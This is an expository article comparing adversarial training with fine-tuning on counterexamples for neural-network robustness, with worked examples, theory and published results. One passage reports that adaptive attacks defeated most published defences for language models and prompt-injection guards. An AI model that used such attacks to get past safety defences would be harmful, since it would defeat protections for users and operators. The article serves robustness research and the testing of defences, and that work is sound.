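# Adversarial training and fine-tuning on counterexamples: two ways to make neural networks robust

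## Robustness, counterexamples and the two training methods

Adversarial training and fine-tuning on counterexamples are two ways to correct a neural network that works well on ordinary inputs but fails on inputs chosen to make it fail. For example, in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a network to read handwritten digits, and it classified 99.2% of the test images correctly. When they shifted the brightness of the pixels by a limited amount, in the direction that raised the network's error, accuracy fell to 6.4%.

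In both methods, engineers search for such failures and train the network on them. In adversarial training, the search runs throughout training, against the current version of the network. In fine-tuning on counterexamples, engineers first finish training the network, then collect its failures and train it further on them.

### What training does

A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters, called weights. If x is the input and θ the weights, the output is f_θ(x). For a network that reads digits, x is a list of 784 brightness values, one for each pixel in a 28 × 28 image, and the output is ten scores, one per digit. The network's answer is the digit with the highest score. Training means finding weights that give the right answers on examples whose correct labels, y, are known.

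The loss, L(θ, x, y), measures how wrong the network is on one example. Classifiers mostly use the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label: about 0.01 if that probability is 0.99, and 2.3 if it is 0.1. Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. At each step the training program takes a batch of examples, computes how the average loss would change if each weight rose slightly, and moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers it:

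θ ← θ − η · (average over the batch of ∇_θ L(θ, x, y))

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. Fine-tuning is the same procedure, but it starts from the weights of a trained network and usually uses a smaller learning rate and less data.

### Robustness and counterexamples

To ask that a network withstand small changes to its input, one has to say which changes count. The perturbation set S(x) holds all the changed versions of x on which the network should still behave correctly. Take a single image of a 7. A common choice limits the largest change to any one pixel:

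S(x) = { x′ : |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i }

Pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1, and Mądry and colleagues set ε to 0.3 for digits. A grey pixel at 0.5 can then take any value from 0.2 to 0.8, and all 784 pixels can change independently at once. Choosing ε means judging which changes leave the correct label the same. An ε above 0.5 is too large, because an attacker could turn every image into the same flat grey and no classifier could tell the digits apart. Text needs a different set of allowed changes. In *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training*, Ivgi and Berant (2021) let an attacker replace a limited share of the words in a film review with synonyms.

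The network is then robust at x if it gives every x′ in S(x) the label y. A counterexample is an x′ in S(x) that the network labels differently, so finding one proves that the network is not robust at x. Proving robustness by checking images one at a time is impractical because S(x) contains too many. There are 2^784, or about 10^236, in which every pixel has moved as far as it can, up or down.

Properties other than robustness have the same form. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2023) defines a property as a set of inputs paired with a set of acceptable outputs, so a counterexample is any input in the set whose output is unacceptable. For example, the inputs might be a range of positions and speeds for two aircraft, and the acceptable outputs might be the manoeuvres that keep them apart. An adversarial example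 is specifically a counterexample to robustness, usually made by slightly changing an input that the network handles correctly.

### The two procedures

Adversarial training changes the loss. In place of the loss on x it uses the largest loss anywhere in the perturbation set:

minimise over θ the average, over the training examples, of max { L(θ, x′, y) : x′ in S(x) }

If that maximum is small enough for an image, no permitted change can fool the network. Finding it exactly is out of reach for most networks, so in practice an attack approximates it. The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which also follows a gradient but holds the weights fixed and changes the pixels. It starts at a random point in the set, moves every pixel by a small step in the direction that raises the loss, pulls back any pixel that has gone further than ε, and repeats. For digits, Mądry and colleagues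 used 40 steps of 0.01. The whole procedure runs as follows:

1. Take a batch of training examples with their labels.
2. For each example, run PGD against the current weights to find a high-loss version inside its perturbation set.
3. Update the weights by gradient descent on those versions.
4. Discard them, take the next batch and return to step 2.

Step 3 is the ordinary weight update with x + δ* in place of x, where δ* is the change that the search found, in the notation of *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020). Step 2 accounts for nearly all the extra computation. With a seven-step search, each update needs seven gradient computations before the one that moves the weights. This is consistent with the estimate in *A Simple Fine-tuning Is All You Need* (Jeddi, Shafiee and Wong, 2020) that PGD training takes 8 to 10 times the computation of ordinary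 training. If the search does not reliably find adversarial examples, the trained network will not resist a stronger attack. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues observed this in several defences that included adversarial training.

Fine-tuning on counterexamples keeps the ordinary loss and changes the data:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way.
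2. Search for inputs on which the finished network fails, and store each one with its correct answer. The search may use an attack, a verifier, a simulator or people.
3. Fine-tune the network on the stored set, usually mixed with the original training data.
4. Stop there, or search the new network, add its failures to the store and return to step 3.

Engineers include the original data to limit drawdown, which is the accuracy a network loses on inputs it used to handle when they change it to fix others. The argument for training on failures in particular is that they contain information the network did not get from its training set. *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation* (2018) makes this argument for a close variant, which generates synthetic images, adds only the misclassified ones to the training set and trains on the enlarged set.

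### A range of methods under one name

Many published methods fall somewhere between these two procedures, depending mainly on how often they search for counterexamples. A stored counterexample is an input that the network failed on when the search found it. Later updates change the network, so that input may no longer be the worst one, or may no longer cause a failure at all. Searching again at each update avoids this problem but takes more computation.

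Methods also differ in whether they keep old counterexamples. Adversarial training can discard them because the original image stays in the training data and the search attacks it again on the next pass. Keeping them matters more when the search runs only occasionally, since a later repair could bring back an earlier fault. The starting point also varies, independently of these other differences. Jeddi and colleagues run a PGD search at every update, as in adversarial training, but start from a network already trained on ordinary images.

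The repeated find-and-fix loop falls in the middle of the range. In the version that Boetius and colleagues analyse, a verifier looks for a counterexample, then a repair step adjusts the weights until the network is correct on every counterexample stored so far. The two steps alternate until the verifier finds nothing. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) ran three rounds against a text classifier, largely with human attackers, and trained a new classifier each time on all the data gathered so far. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) alternated nine times between training an attacker and training a Go program to beat it.

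| Method | When the search runs | Earlier failures | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | Every update | Discarded | From scratch |
| Jeddi and colleagues | Every update | Discarded | A trained network |
| Boetius and colleagues | After every repair | All kept | A trained network |
| Tseng and colleagues, nine-round loop | Once per round | Kept in the training data | The previous round's network |
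| Ziegler and colleagues | Three rounds | All kept | A new classifier each round |
| Ivgi and Berant, "offline" version | Once | One stored set | A new classifier |

A method's place in this range can matter a great deal. Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, compared the two ends on census records, predicting whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They trained one small network on the clean data plus ten attacked copies, all made in advance against an ordinary network, and another with a new PGD search at every update. On clean records, their balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) was similar, at 78.6% and 77.5%. Under new attacks aimed at each finished network, it was 4.5% for the network trained on stored copies and 74.2% for the one trained with repeated searches. An ordinary network with no defence scored 62.8%, so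 training on the stored set was far worse than doing nothing. Noise is unlikely to explain a gap of 70 points between the two methods, although these are small models tested on one dataset, and Rivas and Frank kept only averages for the stored-set runs.

Ivgi and Berant found a milder version of the same ordering in language tasks. On all three of their datasets, searching for attacks during training gave clearly better robust accuracy than attacking a finished model once and retraining. Attacking once and retraining did no better than adding four to eight random synonym swaps per example, and the random swaps took about a tenth of the training time.

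Researchers do not use these terms consistently. Ziegler and colleagues define adversarial training in general as any process of finding inputs on which a model does badly and then training on them. Tseng and colleagues apply the name both to their nine-round loop and to a defence that mixes stored, hand-made board positions into a program's training games. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) uses "offline adversarial training" for training on a set of examples computed once and never updated, while Jeddi and colleagues use "adversarial fine-tuning" for a method that runs a new search at every step. Conversely, Boetius and colleagues count early work on adversarial training as counterexample-guided repair. From here on, "adversarial training" means only training in which the search runs throughout, against the current network, whatever weights the network started from. "Fine-tuning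 on counterexamples" means further training on a stored set, even where the original paper calls it adversarial training, and a loop with several rounds counts as repeated fine-tuning on counterexamples.

### Attacks, verifiers and adaptive testing

For networks trained by either method, researchers usually measure robustness by robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network still classifies correctly under a stated attack. Clean accuracy, the accuracy on ordinary test inputs, does not show whether the training made the network robust. For chatbots and other systems without a fixed set of labels, researchers more often report the attack success rate, the share of attempts that make the system fail.

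Both numbers depend on the attack. An attack, which Boetius and colleagues call a falsifier, can find counterexamples but cannot prove that none exist. A verifier either returns a counterexample or proves that the property holds for every input in the set. Robust accuracy measured with an attack is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, and a better attack can only lower it.

Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, show that a weak search for violations can be very misleading. On pictures of clothing and traffic signs, random sampling from the perturbation set found almost no violations, and the networks scored 100% and over 98% on two definitions of robustness. Yet for ordinarily trained networks, the verifier Marabou could prove robustness on at most 1.5% of the images. Such proofs have so far been easiest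 to get for small networks. The networks in this study had one hidden layer of 100 units, and the team had to replace the usual final layer with one that verifiers could handle.

When no verifier is practical, the evidence for a defence is that attacks on it failed, but an attack can fail because it is weak. To check for this, *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes altering the defended network so that it certainly has adversarial examples, then running the same attack again. If the attack still finds none, its failure on the original network is not evidence of robustness.

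The more general safeguard is an adaptive attack. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines this as an attack built after the defence is complete, with full knowledge of how the defence works, and restricted only by the agreed limits on what an attacker may change. Reusing an older attack is not enough, because its designers tuned it to older systems. Some defences distort the gradients that PGD follows. PGD then fails to find adversarial inputs, although, as *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) points out, there may be as many of them as before. Fine-tuning on counterexamples has a simpler form of this problem. A high score on the stored failures, or on new ones from the same source, may show only that the network has learned those cases, so the informative test is a new search for counterexamples to the fine-tuned network.

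Even researchers who try to test their defences with adaptive attacks have found it hard to do well. Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences, nearly all of which had been tested by their inventors with attacks meant to be adaptive. They got around every one using known techniques fitted more carefully to each defence. Five years later, in *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) did the same to twelve defences for language models. Their attacks had success rates above 90% against most of the defences, while most of the original papers had reported rates near zero. Results from 2026 are similar but less extreme. In *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026), a guard that almost entirely stopped a fixed attack failed in about one episode in three once the attacker adapted to it. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks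 via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), defences with low attack success rates on a fixed benchmark let through up to 50% of adaptive attacks.

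## Why correcting one counterexample can create another

Training on a counterexample changes weights that the network also uses for every other input. Correcting one counterexample can leave others in the perturbation set or create new ones. Both can happen in a classifier with only two weights, which is small enough to work through by hand.

### A worked example

The classifier takes an input x = (x₁, x₂), computes the score w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and answers + when the score is positive. Take the input (0.6, 0.4), whose correct label is +, and let an attacker move each coordinate by up to 0.5. The perturbation set is then a square, running from 0.1 to 1.1 in the first coordinate and from −0.1 to 0.9 in the second. To push the score down as far as possible, the attacker lowers each coordinate with a positive weight and raises each one with a negative weight. The worst-case score is therefore

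w·x − 0.5(|w₁| + |w₂|)

and the classifier is robust at this input if that number is positive.

With weights w = (0, 1), the clean score is 0.4, so the answer is right, but the worst-case score is −0.1, which the attacker reaches at (0.6, −0.1). We can correct this counterexample by adding it to the weights, which is what a gradient descent step on a linear classifier does for an input labelled +, up to the size of the step. The new weights, (0.6, 0.9), give the old counterexample a score of 0.27, but the worst-case score is still negative, at −0.03, and the worst input is now (0.1, −0.1). Adding that point twice gives w = (0.8, 0.7) and a worst-case score of 0.01. This is the lowest score anywhere in the square, so no counterexample is left.

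| Update | Weights | Clean score | Worst-case score | A worst input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 1) | 0.40 | −0.10 | (0.6, −0.1) |
| Add (0.6, −0.1) | (0.6, 0.9) | 0.72 | −0.03 | (0.1, −0.1) |
| Add (0.1, −0.1) twice | (0.8, 0.7) | 0.76 | +0.01 | (0.1, −0.1) |

The second counterexample, (0.1, −0.1), was already a counterexample before the first update. With w = (0, 1) the first coordinate has no effect, so this point also scored −0.1. The first update raised its score, but not enough to correct it. More training on the first point would have worked here too, since adding (0.6, −0.1) a second time gives w = (1.2, 0.8), with a worst-case score of 0.04.

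That is not guaranteed in general, and even in this example it stops working if training on the one point goes on long enough. Each addition of (0.6, −0.1) to the weights changes the score of any other input z by (0.6, −0.1)·z. For z = (0.1, 0.9), a corner of the square, the change is −0.03. Its score starts at 0.9, but after 31 additions the weights are (18.6, −2.1) and the score is −0.03. The stored point now scores 11.37, but the classifier fails on an input that it used to get right, so this time the correction did create the counterexample.

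In a neural network, gradients of the loss with respect to the parameters θ replace the inputs in this calculation. A small training step on an input p, with learning rate η, changes the loss on another input z by about −η ∇_θL(z)·∇_θL(p). Correcting the network at p therefore tends to lower the loss at z if the dot product of the two gradients is positive, and raise it if the dot product is negative.

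### Danskin's theorem

Adversarial training deals with counterexamples that earlier corrections create by searching for new ones before every update. Each update still uses only one altered version of each image, but Mądry and colleagues use Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, to explain why they expect progress on all the others.

Write φ(θ) for the worst-case loss on one example, the maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) over the permitted changes δ. Gradient descent on φ needs its gradient, which looks awkward to compute because the worst δ moves whenever the weights change. By Danskin's theorem, if the loss is smooth in the weights and there is a single worst change δ*, this movement can be ignored:

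∇φ(θ) = ∇_θ L(θ, x + δ*, y)

This justifies an ordinary weight update at the worst input. In the worked example, the weights (0.6, 0.9) have a single worst input, (0.1, −0.1). As long as both weights stay positive, the worst-case score is exactly 0.1w₁ − 0.1w₂. Each addition of (0.1, −0.1) to the weights raises this score by 0.02, so raising it from −0.03 to above zero took two additions.

The theorem requires the search to find the true worst input, but PGD may stop at a local maximum instead. Mądry and colleagues address this by applying the theorem to a smaller region in which the input PGD found is the worst. The training step then reduces the worst-case loss over that region, which improves the network on one real adversarial example but may not reduce the loss elsewhere in the set. Training can also stall if the search picks the wrong input. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial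 Robustness* (2023) describes a case in which the gradient at such an input is zero, so the weights do not change.

The evidence that PGD searches well enough is experimental. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images. The runs ended at many different points, but their losses were similar, with no extreme outliers. When they trained on the inputs PGD found, the adversarial loss fell steadily. They acknowledge that these results do not rule out a rare, much worse input that gradient-following searches miss.

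Even when the search finds an input with the highest possible loss, training on it can raise the worst-case loss if other inputs tie with it. Mądry and colleagues had concluded that a step on any one of the tied inputs lowers the worst-case loss, provided the gradient at that input is not zero. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gave a counterexample in which such a step raises the worst-case loss at any learning rate.

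The two-weight classifier can fail in this way as well. Take a different input, (0, 0.6), again labelled +, with w = (0, 1) and the same limit of 0.5. The worst-case score is 0.1, so the classifier is already robust there, but the usual loss is still well above zero at this score, so training continues. Every input on the bottom edge of the square, from (−0.5, 0.1) to (0.5, 0.1), has the same worst-case score. If the search returns the right-hand end, adding t times that point to w changes the worst-case score to 0.1 − 0.24t, which is lower for every positive t. With t = 1 it is −0.14, and the left-hand end is now a counterexample.

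The original proof showed that the worst-case loss rises when the weights move along the gradient. The inference from this was that the loss falls when they move the opposite way, but at a tie it can rise both ways. To fix this, Latorre and colleagues propose using several adversarial examples of the same input and, as *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains, looking for the best weighted combination of their gradients. In the example, the average of the two ends is (0, 0.1), and adding it raises the worst-case score to 0.11.

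Exact ties are probably rare in large networks, but near-ties seem common, since Mądry and colleagues found losses that were close together. How much they matter in practice is less clear. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, Latorre and colleagues' method improved robustness faster than PGD training in the early stages and was more stable. But PGD training did better on networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation, two very common components, and Latorre and colleagues say that current theory cannot explain why.

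### When training drops old counterexamples

Danskin's theorem concerns small steps. If the learner instead refits completely to each new set of adversarial examples and then discards that set, it can keep returning to earlier classifiers. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022) prove this for linear classifiers in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*.

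Suppose one feature averages +0.2 in the class labelled + and −0.2 in the class labelled −, and the attacker can shift it by 0.5. If the classifier gives the feature a positive weight, the attacker moves the two averages to −0.3 and +0.3. A classifier refitted to the shifted data learns a negative weight. The attacker then shifts the original data the other way, to +0.7 and −0.7, and the next refit makes the weight positive again. Balcan and colleagues show that with enough features of this kind, and a strong enough penalty on large weights, the weights never converge. Minimising the worst-case loss directly, using the exact formula for the worst shift, leads to a robust solution that gives these features no weight.

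Gradient-based adversarial training can avoid the cycle in at least one linear setting. Li, Fang and colleagues (2019) show that when a straight boundary separates the two classes and the attacker's total shift is limited, this training approaches the boundary with the widest margin. Their result and that of Balcan and colleagues rest on different assumptions about the data and the attack, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the step size. Balcan and colleagues' result does show that an exact search for the worst case is not enough if the learner fits only the newest failures.

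### The cutting-set method

The other way to avoid going in circles is to keep every counterexample. Optimisation researchers worked out this approach long before anyone applied it to neural networks. Mutapcic and Boyd (2009), in *Cutting-set methods for robust convex optimization with pessimizing oracles*, set out a general version for design problems in which some quantities are uncertain. The task is to choose a design θ with the lowest cost such that a constraint f(θ, u) ≤ 0 holds for every u in a set U, which is usually infinite. The method replaces U with a finite list:

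1. Put only the expected value of u on the list.
2. Find the cheapest design that satisfies the constraint for every case on the list.
3. Search all of U for the case that violates the constraint most under this design.
4. If the violation is within a chosen tolerance V, stop. Otherwise add the case to the list and return to step 2.

The name refers to how each new case cuts away some of the remaining designs, including the current one. To repair a network this way, an engineer would treat θ as the weights and u as the input. Step 2 is then the fine-tuning, and step 3 is the search for a counterexample.

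Mutapcic and Boyd prove that the method stops under three conditions. The search must find the exact worst case, the designs allowed at the start must fit inside a ball of some radius R, and the violation must change by no more than G for each unit of change in the design. The proof is short. Each rejected design violated some case by more than V, and every later design satisfies that case. Violations change by at most G per unit of distance, so each new design must be more than V/G away from every earlier one. Only a limited number of points that far apart fit in the ball. For a design with n adjustable numbers, the number of rounds is at most

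(RG/V + 1)ⁿ

This bound is finite but can be enormous. If RG/V is 100, the bound is 10,201 rounds for two adjustable numbers and about 10^2004 for a thousand. Mutapcic and Boyd needed far fewer rounds in practice. In one test, they chose the settings of 40 antennas to suppress signals from unwanted directions when the antennas' positions were uncertain by up to 0.03 of a wavelength along each axis. The method had a very good design after 10 rounds and met its tolerance in 20.

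With every antenna exactly in place, the robust design was much worse than the ordinary one, letting through unwanted signals at a gain of 0.205, against 0.0026. But the ordinary design was extremely sensitive to errors in position, while the robust design's gain rose only to 0.212 in the worst case.

Mutapcic and Boyd also tried discarding some stored cases, keeping at most the 250 most violated ones in a test problem with 50 variables. Progress became slower and more erratic, but the method still reached the best solution. An approximate search is riskier, because it underestimates the worst violation and the method may stop too soon.

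For neural networks, steps 2 and 3 may fail. The counting argument holds even if the problem is not convex (roughly, bowl-shaped, so that a local minimum is also a global one), but step 2 may then be too hard to solve. Fine-tuning a network lowers the average loss on the stored cases but may not satisfy all of them. Step 3 usually has to rely on an approximate search. Boetius and colleagues prove that the repair loop ends for linear classifiers if it always gets the worst counterexample, but it is not known whether the same is true for networks with a bounded set of inputs.

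Each round also takes more computation as the list grows. *First-order algorithms for robust optimization problems via convex-concave saddle-point Lagrangian reformulation* (2021) describes methods that need less computation and solve the designer's and the attacker's problems together. For convex problems, one of them brings every violation below a small tolerance V in a number of iterations that grows as 1/V². This is closer to adversarial training, which also searches for attacks and updates the weights together.

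### Why stored points cannot cover the set

The perturbation set is too large to cover by collecting more counterexamples. Suppose an engineer wants every permitted version of an image to lie within ε/2 of a stored one, measured by the largest difference in any pixel. With one pixel, two stored points are enough, because each covers half of the range. With two pixels, the set is a square, and covering it takes four points. Each extra pixel doubles the number, so d pixels take 2^d points, or about 10^236 for a 784-pixel digit. A trillion points would cover at most one part in 10^224 of the set. Even with full coverage, the network could still fail inside the box around each stored point, which is half as wide as the original.

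Any protection between the stored points must therefore come from how the network generalises. In the linear example, we can calculate exactly how far this protection reaches. If a point labelled + has score s, every input whose coordinates each differ from it by less than s/(|w₁| + |w₂|) is also classified correctly. With the final weights, (0.8, 0.7), the original input (0.6, 0.4) scores 0.76 and the distance is about 0.507, so this one point protects the entire square. With the weights after the first correction, (0.6, 0.9), the distance is 0.48, just short of the 0.5 needed to cover the square.

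Networks have no such simple formula, but a stored point similarly protects the inputs around it if the network is confident at that point and its output changes slowly nearby. Adding more stored points does not ensure either condition, as Rivas and Frank found with their census network.

Adversarial training cannot cover the set either. It uses one altered version of each image per pass, so a thousand passes would produce only a thousand points per image. Its advantage is that it chooses each point by searching for where the current network is weakest.

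### What learning theory proves

Learning theorists have worked out when generalisation from counterexamples can be guaranteed. In *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021) study a learner that does not know the perturbation set and can only consult a perfect attack oracle. The learner submits a classifier and a labelled example, and the oracle checks whether the classifier is correct on every perturbation in that example's set. This setting matters because people often care about changes that have no exact formula. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) gives the example of changes that "are indistinguishable to the human eye".

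What a learner can achieve depends on the class of classifiers it chooses from, such as all linear classifiers or all settings of a network's weights. Two measures of a class's size matter here. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. The Littlestone dimension, written D below, is the number of mistakes an opponent can force the best possible learner to make by choosing inputs one at a time, when some classifier in the class fits all the answers.

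The class of classifiers that answer + for every number up to some cut-off and − for every larger number has VC dimension 1, because no cut-off can label a smaller number − and a larger one +. If there are 1,024 possible cut-offs, an opponent can force 10 mistakes by repeatedly asking about the middle of the remaining range and declaring each answer wrong, which halves the range each time. If the cut-off can be any real number, the opponent can continue forever, so D is infinite.

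In 2019 the same three researchers had proved that a learner who knows the perturbation set can robustly learn any class with a finite VC dimension, which is also the condition for ordinary learning. They found in 2021 that the condition is stricter when the learner has only the oracle. A class is then robustly learnable for every possible perturbation set if and only if D is finite.

Their simplest algorithm, CycleRobust, closely resembles repeated fine-tuning on counterexamples. It gives the oracle the current classifier and each training example in turn. Whenever the oracle returns a counterexample, the algorithm stores it and updates the classifier. It repeats this process until a complete pass through the training set produces no counterexamples. The loop must end because every counterexample is a mistake by the learner, and the best learner makes at most D mistakes.

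This guarantee assumes that some classifier in the class is perfectly robust. To get the robust error rate below r with probability 1 − δ, CycleRobust then needs, ignoring constant factors,

m = (D + log(1/δ)) / r training examples and m × D oracle calls

For the 1,024 cut-offs, an error rate of 1% and 95% confidence, this comes to about 1,300 examples and 13,000 calls. If no classifier in the class is perfectly robust, a related algorithm guarantees a robust error of at most twice the lowest achievable, plus r.

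The figures are much less useful for neural networks. With weights of unlimited precision, even small networks can represent any real cut-off, so D is infinite. On a computer, D is finite. A network with a million 32-bit weights has at most 2^32,000,000 settings, so D is at most 32 million. At that limit, the same formula gives about 3 billion examples and 10^17 oracle calls. Better results are possible for particular classes, such as linear classifiers, for which Montasser and other colleagues gave an efficient algorithm in 2020. The number of calls it makes depends on the numerical precision.

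A more elaborate algorithm in the 2021 paper can need fewer examples. It runs CycleRobust on many small subsets of the data and takes a majority vote. The number of examples then depends on the VC dimension and a related quantity rather than D, but the number of oracle calls can grow exponentially in those quantities.

Ordinary data cannot fully replace the oracle calls. For the cut-off classifiers, any learner needs a number of calls proportional to D, even if it knows the distribution of ordinary inputs perfectly, because only the oracle can provide information about the perturbation set.

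Real attacks such as PGD are imperfect oracles. With them, Montasser and colleagues can guarantee a low error rate only against the same attack used in training, and only if that attack does not adapt over time. Their algorithm keeps updating until one classifier withstands enough attacks in a row. A stronger attack may still succeed far more often.

They also consider a deployed system whose operator sees every successful attack, learns the correct label and updates the classifier. If the class contains a perfectly robust classifier, the best learner suffers at most D successful attacks in total, even if the attacker changes methods. When they wrote, no comparable guarantee was known for adversarial training. Nobody even knew whether a network trained against PGD would withstand PGD on new inputs, and in experiments deep networks often had not.

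## Image classifiers: stored adversarial examples against fresh ones

Much of the early work on both methods used image classifiers. Between 2013 and 2017, researchers moved, with some reversals, from keeping a pool of adversarial examples to making new ones at every update. These changes were mainly due to how fast and how strong the available attacks were.

### The first pool and the one-step attack

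The earliest design already mixed old and new adversarial examples. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues trained a digit classifier on ordinary images and a pool of adversarial examples, part of which they replaced with new ones during training. They kept a separate pool for each layer, attacking the values passed between layers as well as the input images. The test error on ordinary digits fell below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for a similar network trained with a penalty on large weights and about 1.3% for one trained with dropout, which switches off random units during training. They gave no figure for how well the trained network withstood a new attack.

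Their attack solved a slow optimisation problem for every image, which made it expensive to replace the whole pool often. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced an attack that needs only one gradient computation:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇_x L(θ, x, y))

The sign is +1 for each pixel where more brightness raises the loss and −1 where more brightness lowers it, so every pixel moves by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. This finds the exact worst case for a linear classifier, such as the point (0.1, −0.1) in the worked example. It only approximates the worst case for a neural network, but the approximation works well if the loss is nearly linear in the pixels over a distance of ε.

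Small changes to many pixels add up. Suppose an image of a digit has 784 pixels, ε is 0.25 and the gradient has an average size of 0.01 per pixel. The attack raises the loss by about 784 × 0.25 × 0.01 = 1.96. If the network gave the correct label a probability of 0.99, the attack lowers it to about 0.14. Changing each pixel by 0.25 in a random direction would typically change the loss by only about 0.07, because most of the effects cancel.

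With such a cheap attack, Goodfellow and colleagues could make new adversarial examples at every update. They gave equal weight to the ordinary image and its attacked version:

½ L(θ, x, y) + ½ L(θ, x′, y)

After this training, one-step examples fooled the network 17.9% of the time, compared with 89.4% for an ordinary network. The error on clean digits also fell, from 0.94% to 0.84%. Training on random noise of the same size had almost no effect on the error on adversarial examples, which was 86.2% with one kind of noise and 90.4% with another.

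The 17.9% is limited evidence of robustness, because it comes from the same attack that the network had trained against. That attack may also have become weak. One-step examples made against the original network fooled the new network 19.6% of the time, slightly more often than examples made against the new network itself. Normally an attack does better when it can use its target's gradients.

Mądry and colleagues later found that when ε is large, networks trained on one-step examples have no robustness to PGD. The one-step attack produces a narrow range of examples, and the network learns to handle those in particular. When ε is small, the loss is often close enough to linear that one step finds nearly the same examples as PGD, so the training works better.

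### DeepFool and a better stored set

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, went back to a stored set but filled it using a more accurate attack. DeepFool looks for the smallest change that alters the network's answer. For a linear classifier with score f(x) = w·x + b, that change is the shortest line to the boundary where the score is zero:

r = −(f(x) / ‖w‖²) · w

Here ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. In the worked example, the final classifier has weights (0.8, 0.7) and gives the input (0.6, 0.4) a score of 0.76. The formula gives r ≈ (−0.54, −0.47), which moves the input to (0.06, −0.07), where the score is zero. DeepFool treats a neural network as linear around the current image, takes this step, and repeats from the new image until the network's answer changes. It usually needs fewer than three steps.

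Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used DeepFool to attack the training images of four networks, then fine-tuned each network on the altered images for five epochs, or passes through the training data. They used the same stored images in every epoch, left out the originals and halved the learning rate. They then ran DeepFool on the fine-tuned networks and measured the average size of the smallest change it found, relative to the size of the image. The average rose by about 50% for the two digit networks and about 40% for one of the two CIFAR-10 networks.

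When they repeated the experiment with stored one-step examples, robustness sometimes fell. The two kinds of example also had opposite effects on clean test error:

| Network | Before fine-tuning | After DeepFool examples | After one-step examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, convolutional | 1.0% | 0.8% | 4.4% |
| Digits, fully connected | 1.7% | 1.5% | 4.9% |
| CIFAR-10, Network in Network | 11.5% | 11.2% | 21.2% |
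| CIFAR-10, LeNet | 22.6% | 20.0% | 28.6% |

They attribute this to the one-step changes being too large. They had set a single ε for each network, high enough to fool it on 90% of images, and the changes were typically several times the size of DeepFool's. At that size, an attack can turn a 1 into something that really looks like a 7, and fine-tuning then teaches the network a wrong label. To check this, they doubled and tripled the size of DeepFool's changes before fine-tuning, and robustness fell as the changes grew.

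So one stored set can help if its examples are good, but the gain here was modest. For the CIFAR-10 network that improved by 40%, the smallest change needed to fool it rose from an average of 2.3% of the size of the image to about 3.2%. An attacker allowed somewhat larger changes could still fool the network on a typical image. Searching for new examples at every epoch would have been slow, because DeepFool took 1.1 seconds per image for this network on a laptop, or about 15 hours for 50,000 training images.

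### PGD training

Mądry and colleagues combined a stronger search with new examples at every update. PGD repeats the one-step attack with a smaller step α and recomputes the gradient each time:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇_x L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

The symbol Π denotes projection back onto the perturbation set. The gradient is recomputed at each step because the direction that increases the loss can shift as the image changes.

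On digits, with ε = 0.3, the network trained this way classified 98.8% of clean images correctly and 89.3% under the strongest attack they tried, which ran PGD for 100 steps from 20 random starting points. CIFAR-10 was much harder. The attacker could change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, and training used seven steps of size 2. An ordinary version of the network scored 95.2% on clean images. The table gives the results for the adversarially trained version:

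| Images used to test the network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Clean | 87.3% |
| One-step attack on the network itself | 56.1% |
| 7-step PGD on the network itself | 50.0% |
| 20-step PGD on the network itself | 45.8% |
| 7-step PGD on a separately trained robust copy | 64.2% |
| 7-step PGD on an ordinarily trained copy | 86.0% |

A robust accuracy of 45.8% is a large improvement. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) later found in *Adversarial Training for Free!* that an ordinary network scored 0.00% under 20-step PGD. But the adversarially trained network still failed on more than half of the attacked images.

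The last row of the table shows how misleading a test on stored failures can be. Adversarial images made against an ordinary network lowered the robust network's accuracy by only 1.3 points, while images found by searching against the robust network itself lowered it by more than 40.

### A direct comparison on clothing and traffic signs

Casadio and colleagues compared several kinds of training on the same networks, with ε = 0.1. Their datasets were Fashion-MNIST, which contains small grey pictures of clothing, and a reduced set of German traffic signs with ten classes and 12,660 training images. Each small network trained for 100 epochs. Besides ordinary training, they tried three approaches:

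- **Data augmentation** added two altered versions of each image to the training set, made either at random or with the one-step attack.
- **Adversarial training** searched with PGD.
- **Training on a logical constraint** kept the ordinary loss and added a penalty, with a weight of 0.2, for breaking a stated rule. PGD looked for inputs that broke it.

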